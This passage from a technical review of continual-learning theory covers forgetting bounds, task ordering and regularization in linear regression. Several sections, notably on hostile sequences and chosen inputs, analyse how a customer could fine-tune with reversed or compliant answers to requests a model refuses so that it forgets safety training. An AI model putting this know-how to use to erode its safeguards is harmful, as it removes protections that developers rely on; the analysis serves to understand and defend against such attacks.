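For a sequence of $k$ tasks with inputs of size at most 1, Levinstein and colleagues bound the expected average loss by $5\ln k/k$, using a fixed penalty of $\lambda = \ln k - 1$. In a sequence of 100 tasks, this penalty lets a one-example task move the weights about 22 per cent of the way to fitting its example. The developer must know the total number of tasks in advance to set the penalty. Stopping training on each task after a fixed number of gradient steps has a similar effect and gives the same bound. Increasing the penalty from task to task on a suitable schedule improves the rate to $1/k$.

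They also show that no method can make the loss over all tasks shrink faster than $1/k$, because some tasks are still unseen. Suppose there are $k$ tasks with perpendicular inputs of length 1, and each target is unpredictably $1/\sqrt k$ or $-1/\sqrt k$. After $k$ random draws, about 37 per cent of the tasks are still unseen. A model that fits the seen tasks exactly and predicts zero on the rest has an average loss of about $0.37/k$ over all tasks. This loss comes entirely from unseen tasks, and forgetting is zero.

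Levinstein and colleagues compared their rates for training with a penalty to a rate of $k^{-1/4}$ for training without one, and the comparison seemed to favour the penalty. Dereziński and Dong later proved that training without a penalty has the same worst-case rate, at least when tasks are drawn at random, so any advantage of a penalty must come from constant factors or from particular collections of tasks. When tasks require different outputs for the same inputs, a penalty can at best spread the error across them.

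### The rates compared

| Task order | Bound on the worst case | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | $T^2/\sqrt k$ and $T^2(d-r)/(2k)$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Cyclic | order $T^3/k$ | Kong and colleagues, 2023 |
| Cyclic, lower bound | $T^2/(24ek)$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Random | $9(d-r)/k$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Random | order $k^{-1/4}$ | Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 |
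| Random | order $k^{-1/2}$ | Attia and colleagues, 2025 |
| Random | order $k^{-3/4}$ | Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 |
| Random | order $1/k$ | Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 |
| Random, fixed penalty | order $\ln k/k$ | Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 |
| Random, growing penalty | order $1/k$ | Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 |
| Random, any method, lower bound | order $1/k$ | Levinstein and colleagues, 2025 |

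The difference between the exponents is easier to judge when measured in steps. The next table gives bounds on the expected loss over all tasks, scaled so that the largest possible loss is 1.

| Bound | Falls below 1 after | Falls below 0.1 after |
|---|---|---|
| $4/k^{1/4}$ (2025) | 256 steps | 2,560,000 steps |
| $10\ln k/k$ (2025, fixed penalty) | 36 steps | 648 steps |
| $3/(k+1)$ (2026) | 3 steps | 30 steps |

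A step here is a complete training run on one task, so 30 steps means 30 consecutive fine-tuning runs. At the intermediate rate of $k^{-1/2}$, lowering a bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. Statements about forgetting under random orders that rely on the 2025 rates for plain training are now far too pessimistic.

### When the task distribution replaces the order

A bound for the worst collection of tasks may describe few of the collections that arise in practice. In *From Order to Distribution*, Xu and Ma (2026) instead study how fast forgetting decays when each new task is drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution. The model may never see the same task twice, and task order plays no separate role because every order is equally likely.

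For a symmetric matrix $A$, let $S(A)$ be the average of $PAP$ over the distribution, where $P$ is a task's projection. If $A$ records the squared error in each direction, $S(A)$ is what remains of it, on average, after training on one more task. Xu and Ma show that forgetting depends on the largest factor $\rho$ by which $S$ can multiply a matrix. Barring special cases,

$$F(k) = c\,\rho^{\,k-1} + \text{terms that shrink faster},$$

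where $c$ depends on the tasks and on $w^*$. The factor lies between 0 and 1. If it is below 1 and $c$ is not zero, forgetting decays exponentially, which is much faster than $1/k$. They also prove an upper bound of the same exponential form that holds without those conditions.

Exponential decay for each fixed pair of tasks doesn't contradict the lower bound of order $1/k$, because a worst-case bound has to allow for a different pair at every $k$. Suppose that each step draws one of two tasks whose solution lines cross at an angle $\theta$. Half the draws repeat the latest task and change nothing, and the other half multiply the squared error by $\cos^2\theta$, so $\rho = (1+\cos^2\theta)/2$. This is 0.75 at 45 degrees and 0.995 at 5.7 degrees. At either angle the forgetting, roughly $\frac12\sin^2\theta\,\rho^{k-1}$, decays exponentially. But for any number of steps $k$ there is a pair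 of tasks with $\sin^2\theta \approx 2/k$, and its forgetting after $k$ steps is about $1/(ek)$. Xu and Ma associate the $1/k$ law with the boundary case $\rho = 1$.

The factor $\rho$ is close to 1 when some pattern of error barely shows up in a typical task. If each task constrains $r$ randomly oriented directions out of $d$, then $\rho$ is at least about $1 - 2r/d$, and Xu and Ma estimate that forgetting starts to fall noticeably only once $kr$ is comparable to $d$. With a million weights and tasks of rank 1,000, this takes about 1,000 tasks. They argue that forgetting decays slowly because progress towards $w^*$ is slow, not because later tasks overwrite more. A more varied family of tasks lowers $\rho$, because different tasks expose different parts of the error. Some task distributions cause no forgetting at all, for instance those in which each task fixes the values of some individual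 weights and leaves the others alone.

The paper's simulations, with 192 weights and tasks of rank 48, agreed with the predicted rates, and forgetting after many steps fell as the tasks became more varied. The data were synthetic and satisfied every assumption of the theory, so the simulations test the mathematics but not its application to neural networks. The paper is a preprint, but its account is still more informative than a worst-case rate for someone who knows which tasks a model will be trained on, because it relates the speed of forgetting to a property of those tasks.

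### What a short hostile sequence changes

When a customer fine-tunes a model once, the customer chooses the task, and the model does not train on the developer's safety data again. If the tasks are compatible, the limit on the sum of losses still holds, but it restricts the model's loss on the customer's task before training on it, not its loss on the safety data. If the developer then retrains the model on the safety data, the loss on that data returns to zero, but how much of the customer's task the model forgets is an open question.

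A random order limits forgetting only on average. With the three lines at 0, 30 and 60 degrees and each task used once, the loss on the first task can reach 0.42 in two of the six possible orders and stays below 0.05 in the other four. Someone who wants the model to forget will pick one of the first two. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues note that many benchmarks, such as those that shuffle the pixels of images, generate their tasks at random, and that in long sequences this alone can reduce forgetting whatever the training method. Real tasks often change gradually, which may cause more forgetting, so low forgetting on a random benchmark is weak evidence that a model will forget little on a sequence somebody has chosen.

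The bounds also provide little information about short sequences. For one fine-tuning run after the developer's training, $k = 2$, and the best bound for random orders, $3/(k+1)$, equals 1, the maximum possible value. The cyclic theorem for three tasks applies only from 12 steps onward. For a single compatible task, the relevant result is the limit of one quarter from the previous section, which holds for every choice of that task.

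Joint realizability matters more than the order or number of steps, because the argument relies on progress towards a common solution, and opposed tasks have none. If training alternates between the two parallel lines of the first section, at 0.6 and −0.6, each step leaves a squared error of 1.44 on the previous task. This error is the same after a thousand passes as after one, even though the cyclic order keeps returning to both tasks.

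## Putting the most dissimilar task next

Someone who has all the tasks in advance can choose each next task by comparing the remaining ones with the model's current weights, instead of using a random order. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, study two greedy orderings that put the most dissimilar task next. Both did better than random order in most of the paper's experiments, but both can fail on task collections that random order handles well.

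### The longest available step

Under the maximum-distance rule, the next task is the unseen one whose solution space lies farthest from the current weights:

$$\tau(t) = \arg\max_{m\ \text{unseen}} \left\| X_m^{+}(X_m w_{t-1} - y_m) \right\|^2 .$$

The vector inside the norm is, up to sign, the change in the weights that training on task $m$ would produce, so the rule picks the available task that would change the weights most. The maximum-residual rule instead picks the unseen task with the highest current loss, $\|X_m w_{t-1} - y_m\|^2$. The loss is easier to compute than the size of the weight change because it requires no trial training.

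The two rules can disagree when inputs differ in size. Suppose one task has an input of length 1 and a solution line 0.1 away, while another has an input of length 0.1 and a solution line 0.5 away. Their losses are 0.01 and 0.0025, so the maximum-residual rule picks the first task, whose line is nearer.

Long steps help because, by the Pythagorean argument of the previous section, each step lowers the squared distance to $w^*$ by its own squared length:

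$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 = \|w_{t-1} - w^*\|^2 - \|w_t - w_{t-1}\|^2 .$$

Training in order of angle made slow progress on the 128 evenly spaced solution lines from the previous section. Under the maximum-distance rule, the second line is perpendicular to the first, so the weights reach $w^*$ in two steps. Sequences that make a model forget almost everything instead place similar tasks next to each other. For instance, the solution line can rotate through a quarter-turn in tiny steps, so that the error changes direction but hardly shrinks.

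### Tests on random data and images

Tsipory and colleagues drew 50 random regression tasks, each with ten examples, for a model with 100 weights, and averaged the results over ten such collections. They compared the two greedy orders with a random order and with one that always takes the nearest unseen task. On average, a random task of this kind removes a tenth of the squared distance to $w^*$, which leaves about 0.5 per cent after 50 tasks. At the first step, the farthest of the 50 tasks removes about a fifth of the squared distance and the nearest only about 3 per cent. Both greedy orders reached a lower average loss than random order, and maximum distance did at least slightly better than maximum residual at every size they tried.

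The advantage depends on having some unusually distant tasks to choose from. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples per task, a random task removes 10 per cent of the squared distance, and the farthest of 50 removes only about 13 per cent. In the experiments, greedy orders gained more in lower dimensions and with more tasks. When the inputs were strongly correlated, every order was slower and extra tasks hardly helped the greedy ones. With these inputs, the maximum-residual order did about as well as random order on tasks with many examples.

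Tsipory and colleagues ran a classification test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They paired the classes at random to make 50 two-class tasks and trained a linear probe, a single linear layer on top of a frozen image network, with a penalty that kept its weights close to their previous values. Over 25 random sets of tasks, both greedy orders led to higher average test accuracy than random order. They also compared the results with a probe trained on all the tasks at once, but did not report a nearest-task order for this test.

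In this setting, the maximum-distance rule required a trial training run on every remaining task at every step, more than 1,200 runs in all. The maximum-residual rule did equally well, and its performance did not drop when the researchers estimated the losses from five images per class.

The network had already learned these 100 classes, so one probe can probably fit all the tasks reasonably well. When Tsipory and colleagues used a network trained on a different set of ten classes, the probe trained on all tasks at once did poorly, and the greedy orders' advantage shrank. Without the penalty, training collapsed under every order.

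### A guarantee for tasks that leave one direction free

Greedy order provably works when each task determines all but one direction of the weights, so that every solution space is a line through $w^*$. The maximum-distance rule then selects the line at the widest angle to the current one. Tsipory and colleagues show that the average loss after one greedy pass through $T$ tasks is at most $1/(eT)$, or about 0.007 for 50 tasks. Forgetting can come close to 1 when tasks of this kind are badly ordered.

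The proof compares each step with a step to the last task's line. That line was available at every earlier step, and the rule always chose one at least as far away, so each step shrank the error at least as much as a step to the last line would have. Let $x$ be the average squared cosine of the angles between the last line and all $T$ lines, itself included. The remaining squared error is then at most $x^T$. The average loss is at most $(1-x)$ times this error, so it is at most $(1-x)x^T$, which never exceeds $1/(eT)$.

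The greedy order may not be the best one. If the best order leaves 1 per cent of the squared distance to $w^*$, the theory guarantees only that the greedy order leaves at most 10 per cent.

### How greedy orders fail

Tsipory and colleagues construct tasks for a model with three weights such that the loss stays above a fixed value however many tasks there are. About half of the solution spaces are lines close to the third coordinate axis, tilted slightly to one side or the other. The rest are planes that also pass close to this axis and all contain the diagonal between the first and third axes. Training begins on one of the lines, at distance 1 from $w^*$.

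Both greedy rules choose all the lines first, because the opposite line is always slightly farther away than any plane. Each step turns the error by a small angle, and by the end of this phase the error has shrunk to about 0.018. Only the planes remain, and alternating between them pulls the weights towards the diagonal and away from all the lines. The average loss falls during the first phase, rises during the second and ends at about 0.00003. Adding tasks does not help, because the construction's tilt shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

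They checked this numerically for collections of 39 to about 40 million tasks and gave an explanation, though not a formal proof. The loss is tiny, but the orderings still count as catastrophic in the technical sense. For 40 million random draws, Dereziński and Dong's bound of $3/(k+1)$ keeps the expected loss below 0.0000001.

A construction in many dimensions provably produces a much larger loss. It has $d$ weights and $d-1$ tasks, numbered from 2 to $d$, and the initial error lies entirely along the first coordinate. Task $m$ requires the error to be zero in all coordinates after the $m$-th and in one further direction. Each training step shifts a little of the error into a new coordinate, where all the earlier tasks require it to be zero. By the end, the squared error in every coordinate after the first is about $1/(4d)$, so the loss on task $m$ is about $\frac14(1-m/d)$.

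Tsipory and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least $1/8 - 1/(4d)$ for any $d$ of 30 or more, under both greedy rules. This bound is about an eighth of the largest possible loss, although they describe it as maximal forgetting. With 1,000 weights, the untrained model has an average loss below 0.001, and training on all 999 tasks raises it more than a hundredfold. Greedy choice fails here because all the available steps are short. Even the longest first step removes only 0.1 per cent of the squared distance to $w^*$, and about 46 per cent remains at the end.

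### Allowing repeats, or switching to random order

The failures disappear if the rule may choose tasks that the model has already seen. The next step then goes to the farthest of all the tasks, so its squared length is an upper bound on the loss of every task. In a single pass, the squared length doesn't bound the loss of tasks already used.

It remains to show that the steps get shorter. The squared lengths add up to at most 1, as in the previous section, but a long step might still come late. Tsipory and colleagues prove that a greedy step can exceed an earlier one by at most a factor that grows like the cube root of the number of steps between them. A long late step would therefore require many fairly long earlier ones, and together these would exceed the total. With repetition, the average loss after $k$ steps of the maximum-distance rule is consequently at most

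$$\frac{4e^{8/3}}{3\,(k+1)^{1/3}} \approx \frac{19.2}{(k+1)^{1/3}} .$$

This bound for greedy orders falls below 1 only after about 7,000 steps. The best rate for random orders at the time was $13/\sqrt{k}$, and the later rate of $3/(k+1)$ widens the gap between the two guarantees. Greedy orders may do better than their bound, since the known lower bound for them is only of order $1/k$.

Repetition helped the greedy orders in the experiments on uncorrelated random data, but on CIFAR-100 it removed their advantage over random order. Tsipory and colleagues could not fully explain the CIFAR-100 result.

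They also propose a hybrid that begins greedily and switches to a random order of the remaining tasks once the steps become too short. With a suitable threshold, any bound of the form $C/T^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ at most 1, that holds for a random single pass also holds for the hybrid if the bound is small enough to be informative. For the failing collection with 1,000 weights, the rate of $13/\sqrt{k}$ gives a threshold of about 0.19 per cent of the initial squared distance. The longest first step is below that threshold, so the hybrid uses random order from the start. On random regression data, the hybrid did better than random order but worse than purely greedy order.

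### Similar or dissimilar neighbours

In earlier work, *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, Bell and Lawrence (2022) treated tasks as points with a distance between every pair, and an order as a route that visits each point once. They expected the shortest route to cause the least forgetting. On synthetic images of stripes, however, the longest route caused less forgetting than the shortest, by 0.056 on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

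They repeated the comparison with a distance based on how sharply the old task's loss curves in the direction of the new task's first training step. The longest route again caused less forgetting than the shortest on all four datasets, by 0.035 to 0.105. (For one dataset, their text gives 0.011 where their table gives 0.105, but the table's other figures fit 0.105.) However, the longest route beat random order by a statistically significant margin only on handwritten digits. The difference between the longest and shortest routes was also smaller with ten tasks than with five.

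Task order also matters when comparing training methods. When Bell and Lawrence swapped the second and third of three tasks, average forgetting changed by 0.11. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026), a study of models that forecast motion, examines how much the ranking of methods changes with task order.

*Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (Li and Hiratani, 2025) derives a formula for the expected final error of a linear model trained on tasks whose inputs are randomly generated with a chosen similarity between each pair of tasks. Suppose tasks A and B have a similarity of 0.8, task C has a similarity of 0.2 to both, and all three share the same teacher outputs. The formula then gives a total error of 3 for an untrained model and the following values after training.

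| Order | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.120 |
| C, A, B | 0.053 |
| A, C, B | 0.037 |

The best order separates the two similar tasks, and the worst one ends with the outlier. Li and Hiratani derive general rules that match both patterns. Neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar, and training should run from the least typical task to the most typical. The rules are approximations for tasks that are roughly equally similar to one another. In their simulations with seven tasks, putting typical tasks last beat random order only when the average similarity was high. They also found that both rules improved accuracy in image classifiers. There, they estimated the similarity of two tasks by training a network on one and testing it on the other.

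All three studies support placing dissimilar tasks next to each other when the goal is a low final loss over all the tasks. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that greedy orders may do well partly because they tend to leave typical tasks until late, which would fit Li and Hiratani's second rule. This also agrees with the two-task theory, in which forgetting is worst at intermediate dissimilarity. In Bell and Lawrence's earlier *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), an intermediate distance between two tasks likewise led to the most forgetting, and both smaller and larger distances seemed to reduce it.

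Placing similar tasks next to each other can be better for other goals. If the model has to perform well on each new task before training on it, similarity helps because the current weights already nearly fit the next task. Tsipory and colleagues use this to explain why some studies that train a separate model for each task recommend placing similar tasks together. Using separate models avoids forgetting, and similarity between tasks makes it easier to transfer what one model has learned to another.

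In these results, dissimilar tasks have different input directions but share a solution, and under those conditions dissimilarity usually helps. In safety training, a dataset of harmful requests with compliant answers could also rank first under both greedy rules, because a model trained to refuse has a high loss on it and must move a long way to fit it. But if this dataset and the refusal training data require opposite answers to the same requests, no solution fits both, so a long step can't bring the model closer to one.

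## Tasks that require different answers

Nearly all the bounds above measure a model's error from $w^*$, a weight vector that fits every task. Lin, Ju and colleagues, in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, do not assume that such a vector exists. Each task $t$ has its own teacher $w_t^*$, and two teachers may be any distance apart. However, the paper makes the strong assumption that every entry of every input vector is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate the expected forgetting exactly.

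*Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) compares eight analyses of continual linear regression, including its own, and only three of them allow more than one teacher.

### Two teachers

Let the model have $p$ weights and each task $n < p$ examples. Then $r = 1 - n/p$ is the share of directions that one task's data leave free. (Earlier sections used $r$ for a task's rank. Goldfarb and colleagues call this share $\beta$.) The loss on task $t$ is $L_t(w) = \|w - w_t^*\|^2$, which equals the expected squared error on a new example without noise. With this loss, forgetting can be negative, because later training may improve the model on an old task.

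Suppose the targets contain no noise. A task's inputs span a random $n$-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a share $1-r$ of the squared length of any fixed vector. Training on task 1 from zero weights therefore leaves an expected loss of $r\|w_1^*\|^2$. Now let $Q$ be the projection onto the subspace of task 2's inputs, and $P = I - Q$. Training on task 2 replaces the part of the weights inside this subspace with the same part of $w_2^*$ and leaves the rest alone, so

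$$w_2 - w_1^* = P\,(w_1 - w_1^*) + Q\,(w_2^* - w_1^*).$$

The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\,L_1(w_2) = r^2\|w_1^*\|^2 + (1-r)\|w_2^*-w_1^*\|^2 .$$

Subtracting the loss before training on task 2 gives the expected forgetting:

$$\mathbb{E}\,F = (1-r)\left(\|w_2^*-w_1^*\|^2 - r\|w_1^*\|^2\right).$$

Lin and colleagues write the same result as $(r^2-r)\|w_1^*\|^2 + \frac np\|w_2^*-w_1^*\|^2$. For teachers of length 1 it gives these values:

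| Teachers | Forgetting at $r=0.5$ | Forgetting at $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| identical | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| perpendicular | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| opposite | 1.75 | 0.31 |

When the teachers are identical, task 2 provides more data about task 1, so the loss on task 1 falls. At $r = 0.5$, forgetting becomes positive once the angle between the teachers exceeds about 41 degrees. If there are more examples than weights, each task has a single best solution and the model keeps nothing from task 1. Forgetting then equals the squared distance between the teachers, which is 4 when they point in opposite directions.

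Target noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $nr\sigma^2/(p-n-1)$ to the forgetting. With 100 examples per task, this is about $\sigma^2$ in a model with 110 weights and about $0.1\sigma^2$ in a model with 1,000.

Forgetting falls from 1.75 to 0.31 mostly because the model learns less about task 1, rather than because spare weights protect what it learned. Lin and colleagues conclude that forgetting goes to zero as $p$ grows, but with a fixed number of examples, learning goes to zero too. Training on task 1 lowers its loss by $(1-r)\|w_1^*\|^2$, which is 0.5 at $r = 0.5$ and only 0.1 at $r = 0.9$. For opposite teachers of equal length, forgetting is $4 - r$ times this reduction, or 3.5 times at $r = 0.5$ and 3.1 times at $r = 0.9$. The final loss on task 1 is 2.25 at $r = 0.5$ and 1.21 at $r = 0.9$, both worse than the untrained model's loss of 1.

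Spare weights also protect less against forgetting as opposing data accumulate. If ten tasks with fresh random inputs and the opposite teacher follow task 1, the expected loss on task 1 at $r = 0.9$ rises from 0.9 to about 2.9, and it approaches 4 as more such tasks are added.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

The factor $1-r$ in front of the distance between the teachers comes from the random inputs. A random set of $n$ inputs captures only a share $n/p$ of the squared difference between two teachers, and this share shrinks as the number of weights grows.

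Someone who chooses the inputs can choose ones on which the teachers disagree. For example, if the teachers are again opposite and of length 1, task 2 can consist of a single example with input $w_1^*$ and target −1. Training on this example moves the weights until $w^\top w_1^* = -1$, while the teacher of task 1 requires $+1$. The squared distance from $w_1^*$ is then at least 4 for any number of weights. The forgetting is about $4 - r^2$, or 3.19 at $r = 0.9$. That is about ten times the 0.31 produced by random inputs, even though this task has only one example and the random task has a tenth as many examples as the model has weights.

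Whoever chooses the task needs to know the direction in which the teachers differ. This is probably easy to find in safety fine-tuning, because someone who wants a model to comply can pick requests that it refuses. The simplest such choice is to reuse the inputs of task 1 with reversed targets, and extra weights don't protect against this either.

Lin and colleagues came close to this case in a two-task experiment, where they found less forgetting when the tasks shared more classes. The first task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is between 0 and 4, and the second was to decide whether it belongs to another set of digits. The network forgot most when the two sets had no digit in common. The second set was then 5 to 9, so the correct answer for each digit in the second task was the wrong answer in the first.

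### When less similar tasks reduce forgetting

With more than two tasks, the same calculation applies at every step. Each new task multiplies the expected loss on task $i$ by $r$ and adds $(1-r)$ times the squared distance between the new teacher and $w_i^*$. After $T$ tasks,

$$\mathbb{E}\,L_i(w_T) = r^T\|w_i^*\|^2 + (1-r)\sum_{k=1}^{T} r^{T-k}\,\|w_k^*-w_i^*\|^2 .$$

Recent teachers count for more than old ones. Every coefficient is positive, so the final loss always rises when teachers move apart. Average forgetting need not, and Lin and colleagues give an example with four tasks. All the teachers have the same length. Tasks 1 and 2 depend on one set of features, and tasks 3 and 4 depend on others, so changing the second teacher alters its distance from the first teacher and no other distance. This distance enters the sum of forgetting over tasks 1 to 3 with the coefficient

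$$c_{1,2} = (1-r)(r^3 - r + r^2) = r(1-r)(r^2+r-1).$$

They state that $c_{1,2}$ is negative, so less similar tasks lead to less forgetting. But by their formula, this holds only when $r$ is below about 0.618, which means each task has at least about 38 examples per 100 weights. In a heavily overparameterized model, the coefficient is positive and less similar tasks cause more forgetting.

At $r = 0.5$, changing the second teacher from identical to opposite lowers the average forgetting by 0.083, the net result of two larger effects. The forgetting of task 1 rises by 0.5, because training on the second teacher now moves the weights the other way. The forgetting of task 2 falls by 0.75, but only because the model learns task 2 much less well in the first place. Its loss on task 2 right after training on it is 1.25 instead of 0.25. The final loss, averaged over the four tasks, rises by 0.19.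 A developer whose safety data come first would see more forgetting on those data even though the average forgetting fell.

The formulas also imply that, if all teachers have the same length, the final loss is lowest when training runs from the teacher farthest from the others to the one closest to them. This agrees with Li and Hiratani's rule of putting typical tasks last. The order that minimizes forgetting is somewhat different. If all tasks but one share a teacher, the odd task belongs in the first half of the sequence but not at the very start, and it should come earlier the more weights the model has. If four or six tasks fall into two equal groups, the best order alternates between the groups. Lin and colleagues found the same patterns when they trained networks on digit images.

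A customer who fine-tunes a model on opposing data creates the worst of these orders for the developer, because the odd task comes last, where its teacher has the largest coefficient.

### Teachers with hidden layers

In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) study a two-layer student network that learns from one small nonlinear teacher network and then from another. The student's first layer turns the input into hidden features, and its output weights, called the readout, combine the features into an answer. When the task changes, the student keeps its first layer but gets a new readout. Lee, Goldt and Saxe derived equations that predict the student's error throughout training when the inputs have very many dimensions. The predictions agreed well with a simulation in 10,000 dimensions.

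In the simplest case, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, enough to represent both teachers. Task similarity is the cosine of the angle between the teachers' first-layer weights. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate similarity, whereas in the linear model with two teachers it grows steadily with the distance between them. The student's separate readouts remove much of the conflict between the teachers' answers. If the second teacher uses the same feature as the first but with the opposite sign, the student can fit it with a new readout of opposite sign and keep its first layer unchanged.

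A fine-tuned language model normally has no separate readout for the customer's data and uses the same output layer to refuse and to comply. In this respect the linear model is the closer analogy, even though it omits the effects of hidden layers.

Lee and colleagues also examined very wide networks, in which they could vary feature similarity and readout similarity separately. Both affected forgetting in complex and sometimes asymmetric ways.

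Lin and colleagues suggest another reason why several studies find intermediate similarity to be worst. Two tasks may share features but use them with opposite signs. A measure that counts shared features would rate these tasks as partly similar, but they cause more forgetting than tasks that share no features.

### Penalties that hold the weights in place

Levinstein and colleagues show that a growing penalty on changes to the weights gives a $1/k$ rate for compatible tasks in random order. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2023) shows when such a penalty helps and when no penalty strength is enough to prevent forgetting.

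Their two tasks still share one best weight vector $w^*$, so the tasks don't require different answers. "Dissimilar" here means that the two tasks' inputs are large in different directions. Tasks can interfere because the targets contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and fitting noisy targets pushes the weights away from $w^*$. The model first fits task 1 by least squares, which gives $w_1$, and then minimizes

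$$\tfrac1n\|X_2w-y_2\|^2+\mu\|w-w_1\|^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. Li and colleagues split the final excess loss into forgetting and "intransigence", which is the loss that remains because the model learned the tasks imperfectly. A larger $\mu$ reduces forgetting and raises intransigence.

They assume that the two tasks' inputs have the same principal directions, which makes it possible to treat each direction separately. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the mean squared sizes of the two tasks' inputs along one direction. For each direction that task 1 uses, the theorem gives an expected forgetting of

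$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\lambda_2(\lambda_1-\lambda_2-2\mu)}{(\lambda_2+\mu)^2}.$$

Without a penalty, this becomes $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}-1\right)$. If $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 1/n$, the forgetting is close to $\sigma^2$ even when there are many examples. Task 2's inputs are so small along this direction that fitting the noise in the targets takes a large change in the weight, and task 1's larger inputs then magnify the error.

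A penalty can fix this if the tasks are only moderately dissimilar. In one of their examples, the inputs along direction A have these sizes. Along direction B, task 1 has no inputs and task 2 has inputs of mean squared size $n^{-2/3}$. The component of $w^*$ along B is 1, and the model can learn it only from task 2. Let $n = 1000$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\mu = n^{-2/3} = 0.01$. The penalty cuts the forgetting along A from 0.999 to 0.008, but the model learns only half of the component along B, which leaves a loss of 0.0025 on task 2. The remaining forgetting and the loss on task 2 both shrink towards zero as the number of examples grows.

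### A pair of tasks that no strength can handle

Li and colleagues construct a pair of extremely dissimilar tasks on which the penalty fails at every strength $\mu$. Task 1's inputs have mean squared size 1 along direction A and $1/n^2$ along direction B, while task 2's have $1/n$ along both. After task 1, the weight along A is accurate and should stay the same, but the weight along B is almost entirely fitted noise and should change. Because task 2's inputs have the same mean squared size in both directions, any single $\mu$ holds both weights equally firmly.

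When $n$ is large and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the excess losses depend only on the product $\mu n$:

| Penalty ($\mu n$) | Excess loss on task 1 | Excess loss on task 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| very large | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is $(1+\mu^2n^2)/(1+\mu n)^2$, which never falls below one half. Training on both datasets at once would give an excess loss of only $2/n$, so the difficulty comes from learning the tasks one after the other.

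Their simulations with 200 weights showed the same progression. On a pair of similar tasks, training without a penalty did about as well as training on both datasets together. On a less similar pair, it failed, but a well-tuned penalty closed the gap with joint training. On the most dissimilar pair, even the best penalty left a large gap.

Tasks with different teachers produce the same trade-off for another reason. Suppose both tasks have plenty of noise-free data, and their inputs are equally large in every direction. A penalty $\mu$ then leaves the weights at $(w_2^*+\mu w_1^*)/(1+\mu)$, on the line between the two teachers. The loss is $\|w_2^*-w_1^*\|^2/(1+\mu)^2$ on task 1 and $\mu^2$ times as much on task 2. For opposite teachers of length 1, the losses are four times the values in the table, with $\mu$ in place of $\mu n$, and their lowest possible sum is 2.

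Training on both datasets together does no better than 2 in this case. The weight vector with the smallest total squared distance to two teachers is their midpoint, which is the zero vector when the teachers are opposite. If the developer weights both tasks equally, the best compromise is therefore a model that has learned nothing. If the developer cares only about task 1, a very strong penalty preserves it, but the same penalty would keep the model from learning anything from an honest customer.

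Different teachers do no harm if the exact difference between them is known. *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (2026) covers tasks whose predictors are linked by a known, invertible mapping, and treats the difference between the predictors as a difference between the inputs. For opposite linear teachers, the mapping is a change of sign. Since $-w^\top x = w^\top(-x)$, flipping the sign of task 2's inputs turns its data into more examples from task 1's teacher. A developer who knew that a customer had reversed the answers could do this, but would more likely reject the data.

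### Remembering which directions matter

The failure with a shared teacher suggests using a penalty that is strong in some directions and weak in others. Elastic weight consolidation sets the penalty on each weight according to how sharply the old loss curves along that weight. Li and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that methods using such curvature information could solve their hard example.

A 2025 follow-up by Li, Wu and Braverman, *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, replaces the number $\mu$ with a matrix $\Sigma$, so that the penalty is $(w-w_1)^\top\Sigma\,(w-w_1)$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of task 1's inputs, leaving out directions in which the inputs are very small, the result is comparable to training on both datasets together. This is plausible because the loss on task 1's data differs from such a penalty only by a constant,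 so the matrix can be used in place of the data.

The matrix's memory use is measured by the number $k$ of vectors needed to define it. With one vector per weight, a model with a million weights would store a trillion numbers. Suppose that task 1's inputs are equally spread over $k+1$ perpendicular directions and that task 2's inputs are small in all of them. A matrix built from $k$ vectors leaves at least one direction unprotected, and fitting task 2's noise corrupts the weight in that direction. The excess loss then stays above a positive constant, regardless of which $k$ vectors are chosen or how many examples the tasks have. As $k$ increases, the excess loss falls until it reaches the level of joint training. In tests with neural networks on shuffled and rotated digit images, an intermediate amount of memory reduced forgetting but did not prevent it.

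Karpel and colleagues point out that storing a full matrix may use more memory than the problem justifies, because a learner with that much memory can avoid forgetting compatible linear tasks altogether. But when two tasks have opposite teachers, even a perfect memory of task 1 only leads the learner to the midpoint between them.

Stopping training early also keeps the weights near their old values, and it takes less computation than minimizing the penalized loss exactly, which is demanding in large models. For this reason, *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) studies training with a limited number of gradient steps.

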